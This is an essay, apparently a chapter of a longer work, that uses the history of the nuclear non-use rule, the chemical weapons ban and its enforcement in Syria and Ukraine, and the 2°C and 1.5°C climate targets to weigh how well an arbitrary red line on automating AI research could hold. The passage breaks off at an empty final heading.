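Russia's war in Ukraine has put the rule under more pressure than any conflict since the Cold War. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's deterrent forces on special alert. That September, as his army lost ground, he moved to annex four Ukrainian provinces, promised to defend Russian territory by every means available, and said he was not bluffing. In November his troops abandoned Kherson, the capital of one of the four provinces. In August 2024 Ukrainian soldiers crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Russia did not respond to either setback with a nuclear weapon.

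The threats had some effect, since fear of escalation was one reason NATO governments kept their own troops out and delayed sending some weapons. But Putin was trying to extend nuclear protection to newly claimed land, and neither Ukraine nor its suppliers accepted the new boundary. All of them did recognise the old line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In November 2022 China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them, and G20 leaders called both inadmissible in a declaration that Russia joined.

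The United States warned Russia that using a nuclear weapon would have catastrophic consequences, but did not say in public what they would be. It could be vague about its response because the red line was clear. Russia knew which act would bring the response, but not how severe it would be.

In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new one required only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it treated an attack by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack by both. Ukraine fired American and British long-range missiles into Russia the same week. Russia responded by striking the city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this attack.

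This resembles the gap between words and deeds under Eisenhower, whose policy paper also made nuclear weapons sound easier to use than they proved to be. The United States has also made small nuclear strikes easier. By early 2020 it had put a warhead of about five kilotons on some submarine missiles, arguing that a small option would make its threats more believable. Schelling had worried that such weapons would tempt governments to make exceptions. When officials proposed the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill with radiation and do limited damage to buildings, opponents argued that it would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war.

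In June 2025 the United States attacked Iran's buried uranium plants with fourteen conventional bombs of 30,000 pounds each. Planners have most often wanted nuclear weapons for deeply buried targets, and Iran could not have retaliated in kind. The United States had spent years developing a conventional bomb for such targets, much as both sides in Europe once paid for forces that could fight without using nuclear weapons.

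Restraint on nuclear testing has become uncertain as well. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, and Russia has not done so since the last Soviet test in 1990. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate had rejected in 1999. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

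Schelling knew of no stronger argument for the test ban than its symbolic effect, because nearly 200 countries would be confirming that nuclear weapons are in a class of their own. As early as 1960 he had noted that a government wanting to use them freely should first make nuclear explosions seem ordinary, for example by using them to move earth. There is only limited historical support for his worry. The rule against use in war grew stronger in the decades after 1945, even as states carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union set off over a hundred explosions for civilian purposes such as creating underground gas storage. New tests would probably not break the rule by themselves, but tests meant to prepare small weapons for the battlefield would give other states a reason to doubt it.

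Schelling was unsure whether the rule could survive one violation. Horror at nuclear weapons might return with more force, or the weapon might prove effective and kill so few civilians that other governments wanted to use it too. He thought the second outcome more likely if the attacker kept strictly to military targets. The 38th parallel recovered some of its authority after armies had crossed it, but governments could see it on a map. The nuclear rule owes much of its authority to an unbroken record, which a violation would end.

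### Whether physics drew the line

Critics of a red line for AI research can object that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is not arbitrary. Nuclear weapons vary smoothly in power, but they all work differently from conventional ones. A conventional bomb rearranges the bonds between atoms, while a nuclear bomb splits or fuses their nuclei, and a kilogram of uranium that splits completely releases as much energy as about 17,000 tons of TNT. Even the Davy Crockett would have killed mainly by radiation, which no ordinary explosive produces. On this view, people recognise the line because it marks a physical difference, so its success doesn't show that a line drawn on a smooth scale would work.

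The physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons is real, and it surely helped establish the rule. But that difference was the same in 1953, when the American Secretary of State called the distinction false, as in 1964, when the president campaigned on it, so it can't explain why the status of nuclear weapons changed over those eleven years.

Some clear physical differences between weapons never became limits in war, such as the one between fission bombs and hydrogen bombs. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, and the largest American one, tested in 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi urged the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such a weapon. President Truman went ahead with the weapon, the Soviet Union followed, and nobody now expects a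 nuclear war to be limited to fission bombs.

The rule also does not follow the physics exactly. A nuclear device undergoes the same reactions whether it explodes under a test site, under a gas field or over an army, but governments have treated only the last as forbidden by the tradition of non-use. The line they drew depends on purpose, because it rules out only use against an enemy. Schelling had made the general point in 1960, when he wrote that a limit's authority lies "in the expectations themselves" and not in the thing they have become attached to.

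But Schelling also held that a workable limit usually has to differ in kind from the alternatives near it, and the rule against using nuclear weapons met that condition very well. Everyone could name the physical difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, instruments could detect it, and no other nearby line was as obvious. The rule is therefore good evidence that a natural difference becomes a limit only when both sides treat it as one. It is much weaker evidence that they could treat a point as a limit when it does not differ in kind from the points around it.

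The rule has also been tested less severely than its long record suggests. The United States could lose in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and remain secure at home, so both could accept defeat without using nuclear weapons. No nuclear state has yet kept the rule while facing imminent destruction by an enemy.

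## The ban on chemical weapons

By 1945 Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have. Even as Allied armies overran the country, a threat that no nuclear state has yet faced, the German army did not use tabun or any other gas in battle. But Germany murdered millions of people who could not fight back, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans.

Schelling considered the absence of gas from the fighting between the main enemies a largely tacit agreement. Any rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" was unambiguous. Governments might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, only in shells or only after a warning. He thought some of these limits made sense, and that many might have been more even-handed in their effect on the war. But each side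 could only guess which limit the other had in mind, and a wrong guess at the start might have ended all restraint.

### Why the armies held back

The European belligerents had already signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas and germ weapons in war. In a passage that Isegoria reprints, Schelling argued that the treaty alone did not explain the restraint. It gave both sides rules they could choose to follow, and each had reason to follow them because the other could retaliate in kind. He compared ready-made rules to the standard contracts people use when they buy a house, which help because they leave less to negotiate.

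The United States had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and still adopted the same rule. In June 1943 President Roosevelt promised not to use gas unless an enemy used it first. The Allies kept stocks near the front in case that happened. That December German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, and the mustard gas poisoned hundreds of people.

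Countries did use gas against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935–36, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China. Fear of retaliation therefore probably explains much of the restraint in Europe.

Flamethrowers and high explosives had no special rule like the one against gas. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), traces that rule to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments agreed not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Nobody yet had such shells, so the promise required little sacrifice. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915 from cylinders instead of shells, so it could claim to have kept its word. After the war, the American chemical industry exaggerated the power of gas to win government support, which made gas seem even more horrible. In Price's account, the line is an accident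 of history that gained moral weight over time.

Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), compared three limits that Britain and Germany had accepted by 1939.

| Limit | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety | A 1936 agreement that both had accepted | Germany abandoned it within months |
| Air forces must not bomb civilians | Statements by both governments in September 1939 | Both were bombing cities by late 1940 |
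| Armies must not use gas | The Geneva Protocol, which both had ratified | It held throughout the war |

Legro argues that military culture decided which limits lasted. The German navy wanted submarines to attack shipping, and the Royal Air Force had organised itself around bombing, so each pushed against the rule that restricted it. The German army trained for rapid movement, which gas slows down, and the British army had little interest in gas. Neither army prepared properly for a gas war, so neither asked to start one.

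Legro's comparison counts against any theory that relies on simplicity alone, because the submarine rule was simple too. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which blurred the distinction between merchant ships and warships. Nothing similar blurred the line on gas, so the two rules may have fared differently partly because the line on gas stayed clearer during the fighting.

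In 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his staff for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He dismissed moral objections on the grounds that everybody had used gas in the previous war, and called the matter "simply a question of fashion". His planners advised against gas because Germany could retaliate and because it would hamper the Allied armies in France. The first reason fits Schelling's emphasis on reprisal, and the second fits Legro's emphasis on what armies wanted. Price's history helps explain why Churchill had to make a special case for gas but not for firebombing German cities.

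### From a promise not to use gas to a ban on having it

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of gas in war. Countries could still make and store it, and many reserved the right to use it in retaliation, so the treaty worked as a promise not to use gas first. It created no inspectors and no procedure for deciding whether a country had broken it.

Iraq, a party to the Protocol, exploited these gaps in its war with Iran in the 1980s. It used mustard gas and nerve agents for years, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in Halabja. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but the Security Council imposed no penalty, partly because several powerful governments preferred Iraq to Iran.

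The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. They promise never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Convention also removed the right to respond to a gas attack with gas.

A ban on possession is harder to define than a ban on use, because ordinary industry depends on poisonous chemicals. Waterworks, for example, disinfect with chlorine, the gas Germany released at Ypres. The negotiators therefore defined chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or police work, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, a waterworks may store chlorine for disinfection, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical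 weapon.

The intended use of a chemical is hard to verify, so the Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules and sets numerical thresholds for when a country must declare a plant and when inspectors may visit.

| Schedule | Typical chemical | Yearly output that a country must declare | Yearly output that opens a plant to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | More than 100 grams | Every declared facility |
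| 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures apply to most of its chemicals, but a few more dangerous ones have lower thresholds. The 30-tonne threshold for phosgene is arbitrary, but this does little harm because the members had years to negotiate the figures, and a factory that exceeds one faces paperwork or an inspection instead of a military response. The prohibition does not depend on the thresholds. Making one kilogram of phosgene for use in a war is illegal, even though no one has to declare so small an amount.

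A chemical weapon can also be illegal before the schedules list it. In 2018 someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, which no schedule included. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Using the poison was already illegal because it was meant to kill, and in 2019 the members added Novichoks to Schedule 1.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the system. Each member declares its weapons, its production sites and the relevant parts of its industry. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find and watch the destruction of stocks. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, as Britain's representative, Roper, acknowledged that autumn in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*.

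Members that suspect cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No member used this right in the Convention's first quarter-century. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources or being wrong in public.

### Tear gas at the edge of the rule

Even the rule "no gas" has an unclear boundary, because governments disagree about whether tear gas counts. French soldiers used tear gas in 1914, months before the chlorine attack at Ypres. A soldier who sees a cloud approaching cannot easily tell which gas it is, so an exception for tear gas may bring back the uncertainty that a ban on all gas avoids.

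The Geneva Protocol's wording left room for argument. The English text covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", while the French has *similaires* (similar) in place of "other". The United States held that the Protocol did not cover tear gas, and it used thousands of tonnes of one type, CS, in Vietnam. Officials first defended CS as a humane way to deal with fighters hiding among civilians, but soldiers soon used it to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers so that other weapons could kill them. This shows how permission for "some gas" can expand to uses that are far from humane.

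In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared by 80 votes to 3 that the Protocol covered these gases too. The United States voted against. In 1975 President Ford gave up the first use of tear gas in war, except in defensive situations such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed pilots. As a compromise, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot-control agents but bans their use "as a method of warfare", a phrase it does not define.

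Russia's war in Ukraine has tested the compromise. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS in a grenade and a soil sample, which Ukraine had collected after an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September. The OPCW said this was the first time a riot-control gas had been confirmed in an area of active fighting in Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2024). A second report (OPCW, 2025) found CS or related compounds in every grenade collected from the dugouts it examined. A third, in June 2025 (OPCW, 2025), also found very low levels on the frame of a wrecked drone.

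These findings established the chemical and the place, but the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the OPCW did not say who was responsible. This matters because both sides accuse each other, and Ukraine (2025) denies that its forces use such grenades. In November 2026 Ukraine presented the results of its own investigation of the Illinka incident and blamed Russian troops. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reports that the investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a drone dropping a grenade. They also traced the grenades to a Russian state manufacturer, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

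According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, Russia's envoy replied that the findings rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. The OPCW confirmed the laboratory results and said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but that does not amount to endorsing the conclusion about who dropped the grenade.

Ukraine counts more than 14,000 incidents since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. These figures come from one side in the war, and outside laboratories have tested samples from only a few incidents. If the figures are even roughly right, the ban has done little to keep tear gas off this battlefield. Russia has nonetheless denied the accusations, whereas the United States defended its use of tear gas in Vietnam as lawful. Russia's denials therefore leave the rule unchallenged. According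 to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama told reporters that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that crossing it would change his calculations. The weapon was distinctive, but the threshold was "some gas", because he did not say how much counted as "a whole bunch". He also did not say how he would respond.

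In June 2013 the White House concluded that the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had used sarin on a small scale several times, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people. It responded by increasing its support for the opposition. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people.

Obama prepared to strike. After the British parliament voted against joining him, he announced on 31 August that he would first ask Congress, where he seemed likely to lose. On 9 September his Secretary of State, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and Obama postponed the vote.

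Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, under American and Russian pressure and to avoid threatened airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The Security Council unanimously backed the disarmament plan, and Syria declared 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). In 2014 ships carried away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which several countries then destroyed. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

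Assad kept some of his weapons and went on using gas. His forces dropped chlorine, which Syria could legally own for civilian use. In March 2017 they attacked the village of Latamenah with sarin and chlorine, and in April they killed dozens of people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. President Trump responded to the Khan Shaykhun attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 killed more than 40 people, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in response. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff 2026) mentions both rounds of American strikes.

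In a 2019 study, researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Most used chlorine, and most came after Ghouta. The United States struck after two of the attacks, or fewer than one in 150. In the earlier worked example, a rival held back only if it saw at least about a 29 per cent chance that crossing the line would bring a response. A Syrian commander could reasonably expect a small chlorine attack to go unanswered, and in practice the line had moved from forbidding all gas attacks towards forbidding only those horrifying enough to dominate the news.

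### Whether the red line failed

Chuck Hagel, Obama's defence secretary in 2013, later said that calling off the strike had damaged the president's credibility. Some critics say it also encouraged Russia to seize Crimea six months later. Obama told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in 2016 that he was proud of the decision, and he rejected bombing a country merely to prove that America was willing to.

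The political scientist Daryl Press had argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat mainly by the other side's present power and interests, and much less by whether it kept its word elsewhere. On that view, Russia would have considered how much Ukraine mattered to the United States, which was much less than it mattered to Russia. The order of events cannot settle the argument, because the fall of Ukraine's pro-Russian president in February 2014 gave Russia a strong reason to act whatever had happened in Syria.

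Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran (2020) distinguish the attempt to deter Syria's chemical attacks from the later demand that it give up its weapons. Deterrence failed and the demand partly succeeded, though compelling a state to reverse course is usually thought to be harder than deterring it. This is understandable because by September 2013 American ships were in position, the demand was specific, and Russia had reasons to want Assad to accept it. Complying was also tolerable for Assad because giving up the declared stocks left him in power. Obama's 2012 statement had given Assad's government, which was fighting for survival, no reason to think that restraint would make it safer.

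Scholars also disagree about the ban itself. Price's *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019) found that the taboo had survived, since most governments condemned the attacks as violations and the Syrian government denied them. In a 2016 book with a similar title, Michelle Bentley argued that politicians exploited the taboo for their own ends and that the focus on gas drew attention away from other killing. By the time of the Ghouta attack, the war had already killed about 100,000 people, almost all with ordinary weapons. Price and Bentley can both be right, because a ban on one weapon may hold while doing little to protect people from others.

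Comparing Syria with Iraq strengthens Price's evidence. Iraq kept its standing in the 1980s and went on gassing people until the war with Iran ended. Missile strikes hit Syria, and investigators named its air force as responsible for the attacks on Latamenah. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. These penalties came late and did not stop Assad, but they kept other governments from treating his attacks as normal. A red line can survive being crossed if others keep calling each crossing a violation and penalize the violator.

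### What inspectors add

Everyone in 2014 knew that Syria was forbidden to have sarin, but they could not tell from the rule whether it had any left. The inspectors doubted Syria's declaration almost at once. Over the years they listed 26 problems, of which they had settled only 7 by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the weapons programme.

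Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors search. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type that had hit Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration in June, and on 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council restored its voting rights by consensus (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

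In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. American diplomats told the Security Council in September that the munitions then awaiting destruction were empty, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), so the operation removed casings rather than poison. The search continues, and Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026) reports that early in November a team found what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

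The inspectors were right to distrust Syria's declaration for more than a decade, but they could not find the hidden weapons while the government that hid them was in power. Inspection worked best on what Syria had admitted owning. Elsewhere it produced well-founded suspicion, which still gave member states grounds to keep the case open and later to suspend Syria. Without inspectors, they would have had only Assad's word and the claims of rival intelligence services.

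Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that the declaration will ever be completely accurate. The OPCW also depends on its member governments for money. In October 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that late payments, particularly by the United States, might force it to cut back its work in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

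## The temperature targets of climate policy

Nuclear weapons and poison gas differ in kind from other weapons, but warming increases gradually, and a world 2.1°C warmer than before industrialisation is only slightly worse off than one 1.9°C warmer. Governments still agreed to keep warming below 2°C, and later to aim for 1.5°C. Of the limits that states have accepted, these most resemble a red line drawn at one point in the gradual automation of AI research.

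### How 2°C became the limit

The economist William Nordhaus suggested the 2°C figure in a 1975 paper and repeated it, with a graph, in 1977. He thought the climate should stay within its normal long-term range, and that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take it outside anything observed in several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory". *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the target to his suggestion and reports that by 2010 he had forgotten making it. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) also traces the target to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s.

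In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases proposed 2°C for a different reason. It expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to rise rapidly beyond that point. Five years later the German government's Advisory Council on Global Change derived the figure from the warmest global average of roughly the last 800,000 years, about 16.1°C. It added a margin of 0.5°C to get a highest tolerable temperature of 16.6°C. The 1995 average was about 15.3°C, or 1.3°C below that limit. Adding the roughly 0.7°C by which the world had already warmed gives 2°C.

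The result depended on the margin, since the same sum gives 1.5°C with no margin and 2.5°C with a margin of a full degree. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, adds that the council took its past temperatures from an obscure 1987 analysis, and that the creators of the method later called all their numerical results provisional.

Jaeger and Jaeger credit the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, later the council's chairman, with persuading Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. European Union ministers adopted 2°C in 1996, and the G8 governments endorsed it in July 2009. That December, the Copenhagen Accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Jaeger and Jaeger report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had not discussed the target in any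 of its documents, and that politicians treated the number as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political choice.

The Copenhagen conference only took note of the accord, and governments formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún. The limit was easy to accept partly because it required nothing of any particular country. Governments at Copenhagen discussed halving world emissions by 2050 but dropped the idea. *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French policy institute IDDRI, calls the temperature limit the most readable formula on offer, but also "the vaguest and the least directly binding".

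Small island states argued that 2°C of warming would put some of them under water, and campaigned for 1.5°C. At Copenhagen and Cancún they won a promise that governments would review the lower figure. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In a 2018 report comparing the two levels, the IPCC found that keeping to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to net zero (no more released than removed) by about 2050, and many governments wrote that date into their plans.

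### Threshold, best bargain or focal point

Jaeger and Jaeger distinguish three ways to justify the 2°C limit. One treats it as the edge of a catastrophe. They test this against a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. Computer simulations suggested that the currents would survive warming of up to 2.5°C, and one assessment found that a collapse would do less economic damage than the word "catastrophe" implies. But in the past, sea level rose by about 20 metres for each degree of warming, over thousands of years, which would justify a limit well below 2°C. The search for a natural threshold therefore yields several possible limits, none of them clearly at 2°C.

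A cost-benefit justification would instead set the target at the temperature where one more small cut in emissions would cost as much as the damage it prevents. By 2008 Nordhaus's own model put this at about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. Jaeger and Jaeger show that cost and benefit curves consistent with Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government could make 2°C look reasonable. But by their calculation, the figures the European Commission cited for its 2°C policy in 2005 would support a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C. The result depends on how much weight the economist gives to the future and on guesses about the cost of very deep cuts.

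They therefore defend 2°C as a focal point in Schelling's sense, and compare it to the speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour in many European cities. Nothing distinguishes 50 from 47 or 53 except that it is a round number. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and one of 100 would make it too dangerous, but a city can choose a number in between, enforce it and learn from the results without knowing exactly where those bounds lie. They think 2°C has the advantage of being roughly linked to the warmest conditions in human history, and that temperature means more to most people than the concentration of a gas. They accept that 3°C, or 2° Fahrenheit, might have worked instead.

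They already expected the world to pass 2°C during this century, but did not count this against the target. They wrote that drivers who speed are no argument against a speed limit. They thought governments should aim to bring the temperature back down in the long run, and perhaps choose a new number after several decades of experience.

The history of the targets supports them on the main point. Nearly every government accepted a number that was not a scientific finding, and kept using it after its weak origins became well known. The history supports them less on which number would last. They called 2 "a much better focal point" than 1.5, but within five years governments had adopted both. Island states, the IPCC's report and repeated use made 1.5°C prominent, although the number itself was not. With two targets, a government could describe the same policy as meeting one and falling short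 of the other, the same problem that competing lines caused in Korea.

The analogy with speed limits is weaker on enforcement. A speed limit sets a rule for each driver, and a camera can catch drivers who exceed it. Jaeger and Jaeger concede that the 2°C target does not specify individual actions, but hope it will still motivate governments, cities and firms.

### The case against the number

The political scientist David Victor and the space physicist Charles Kennel argued in *Ditch the 2°C warming goal* (2014) that the 2°C target was effectively out of reach and let governments pretend to be acting. They also considered average surface temperature a poor measure of the climate's health, because it had risen little since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat and the Arctic warmed. They proposed tracking a set of vital signs, including ocean heat and carbon dioxide concentration. In *Getting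 over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), a reply to critics, they pointed to the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals as a model, with several goals and many indicators based on "what real firms and governments can actually deliver".

Their strongest point is that no government controls the world's temperature, though each can control, for example, how many coal plants it licenses. But governments would find it harder to coordinate on a list of indicators, just as extra facts left Schelling's tax puzzle without an obvious answer. A government judged on a dozen indicators could also emphasize those on which it did well.

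In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Reto Knutti and three other climate scientists considered temperature the best quantity for a climate target, but said that no scientific assessment had clearly defended 2°C as a safe level. They thought the number was useful for anchoring discussion but had failed to bring about the necessary emissions cuts. They also thought it made little difference whether governments aimed for 1.5 or 2°C, because both targets required nearly the same immediate decisions, and that governments needed to agree on how to start cutting emissions more than on where to stop.

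If Knutti and his colleagues are right, the arbitrary choice of 2°C did little harm, because a better-founded target would have required the same first steps. In that case, something else must explain why the steps taken were too small.

### Games with a known and an unknown threshold

A series of experiments examined how groups behave when they face a disaster beyond some threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten, without mentioning the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, with the first ten chips costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15 from a separate €20 that they could not spend. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and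 announced their own pledges, both non-binding.

If everyone gives 15 chips, the group reaches exactly 150 and each player ends with €32.50. If nobody gives any, each ends with €16. A player who holds back one chip while the others give 15 saves €1 and loses €15.05, so nobody gains by giving less. Giving nothing is also stable, because no player can reach 150 alone. The group therefore has to coordinate on the better outcome, and the obvious way to do so is for everyone to give an equal share. In this version 56 per cent of players gave exactly 15, and eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. In each of the other two groups, one player had given far less than promised.

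In another version the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which a computerised wheel set between €10 and €20 after they had contributed. All ten groups averted the loss. In a third version the wheel set the threshold, from 100 to 200 chips, and no group averted the loss. The average pool fell from 151 chips to 77. The players proposed higher targets than before, but 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did no better.

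This is because another expensive chip is worth buying only when the range is narrow. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip above the bottom of the range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, and every chip also pays €0.05, so the player spends €1 to gain €0.20. In a range of 10 chips, the same purchase cuts the chance by ten points and returns €1.55. The player breaks even at a range of 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

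Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups per range.

| Where the threshold could lie | Return on an extra €1 chip | Groups certain to avert the loss | Players who gave what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
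| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance. Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted it would. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same sessions and add no independent evidence.

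An agreed temperature target resembles the certain threshold in that everyone knows where it is. But the certain threshold also worked because missing it automatically brought a loss for everyone, and missing a temperature target does not. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that when a catastrophic threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it, but nature does not enforce 2°C. If the players in the experiment had merely agreed to aim for 150 chips and nothing happened at 149, each cheap chip would have cost €0.10 and returned €0.05, so a selfish player would have bought none. Agreeing on a number also doesn't make the real dangers any less uncertain.

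For a red line between rival states, this suggests that someone has to impose the loss. A state that would reliably respond at an agreed point could give an arbitrary line both features of the certain threshold. The second version of the experiment is encouraging, since doubt about the size of the loss did no harm when players knew where the threshold was. The American warning to Russia in 2022 similarly drew a clear line without stating the response. But the players knew they would lose at least €10 if they crossed the threshold, while a government that crosses a red line may hope to lose nothing, because the state that drew it can back down.

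The players were students risking small sums, and they shared an interest in avoiding the loss, which may not be true of rivals. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes a threshold work than about how governments behave.

### Pledges, law and reporting

Since 2015 the targets have given governments a common measure. Under the Paris Agreement each country submits a climate pledge every five years, reports its emissions in a common format and takes part in a joint review of progress. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly estimate of the gap between the pledges and the targets, which it could not calculate without an agreed temperature.

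Courts have also used the temperature targets. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges took that figure from studies of what the temperature targets required of rich countries. The actual cut was close to 25 per cent, partly because of the pandemic.

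In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, concluded unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The text of the Paris Agreement puts 2°C first, but the judges treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary goal because of decisions the parties had since taken together. They said that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that a state in breach of its duties may have to stop the breach and, in some cases, pay compensation. The opinion is not binding and did not judge any particular country, but it shows how a number that began as a rule of thumb can gain legal weight through repetition, much as the rule against using nuclear weapons had grown stronger by 1964, after nineteen years of restraint.

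### The record to the end of 2026

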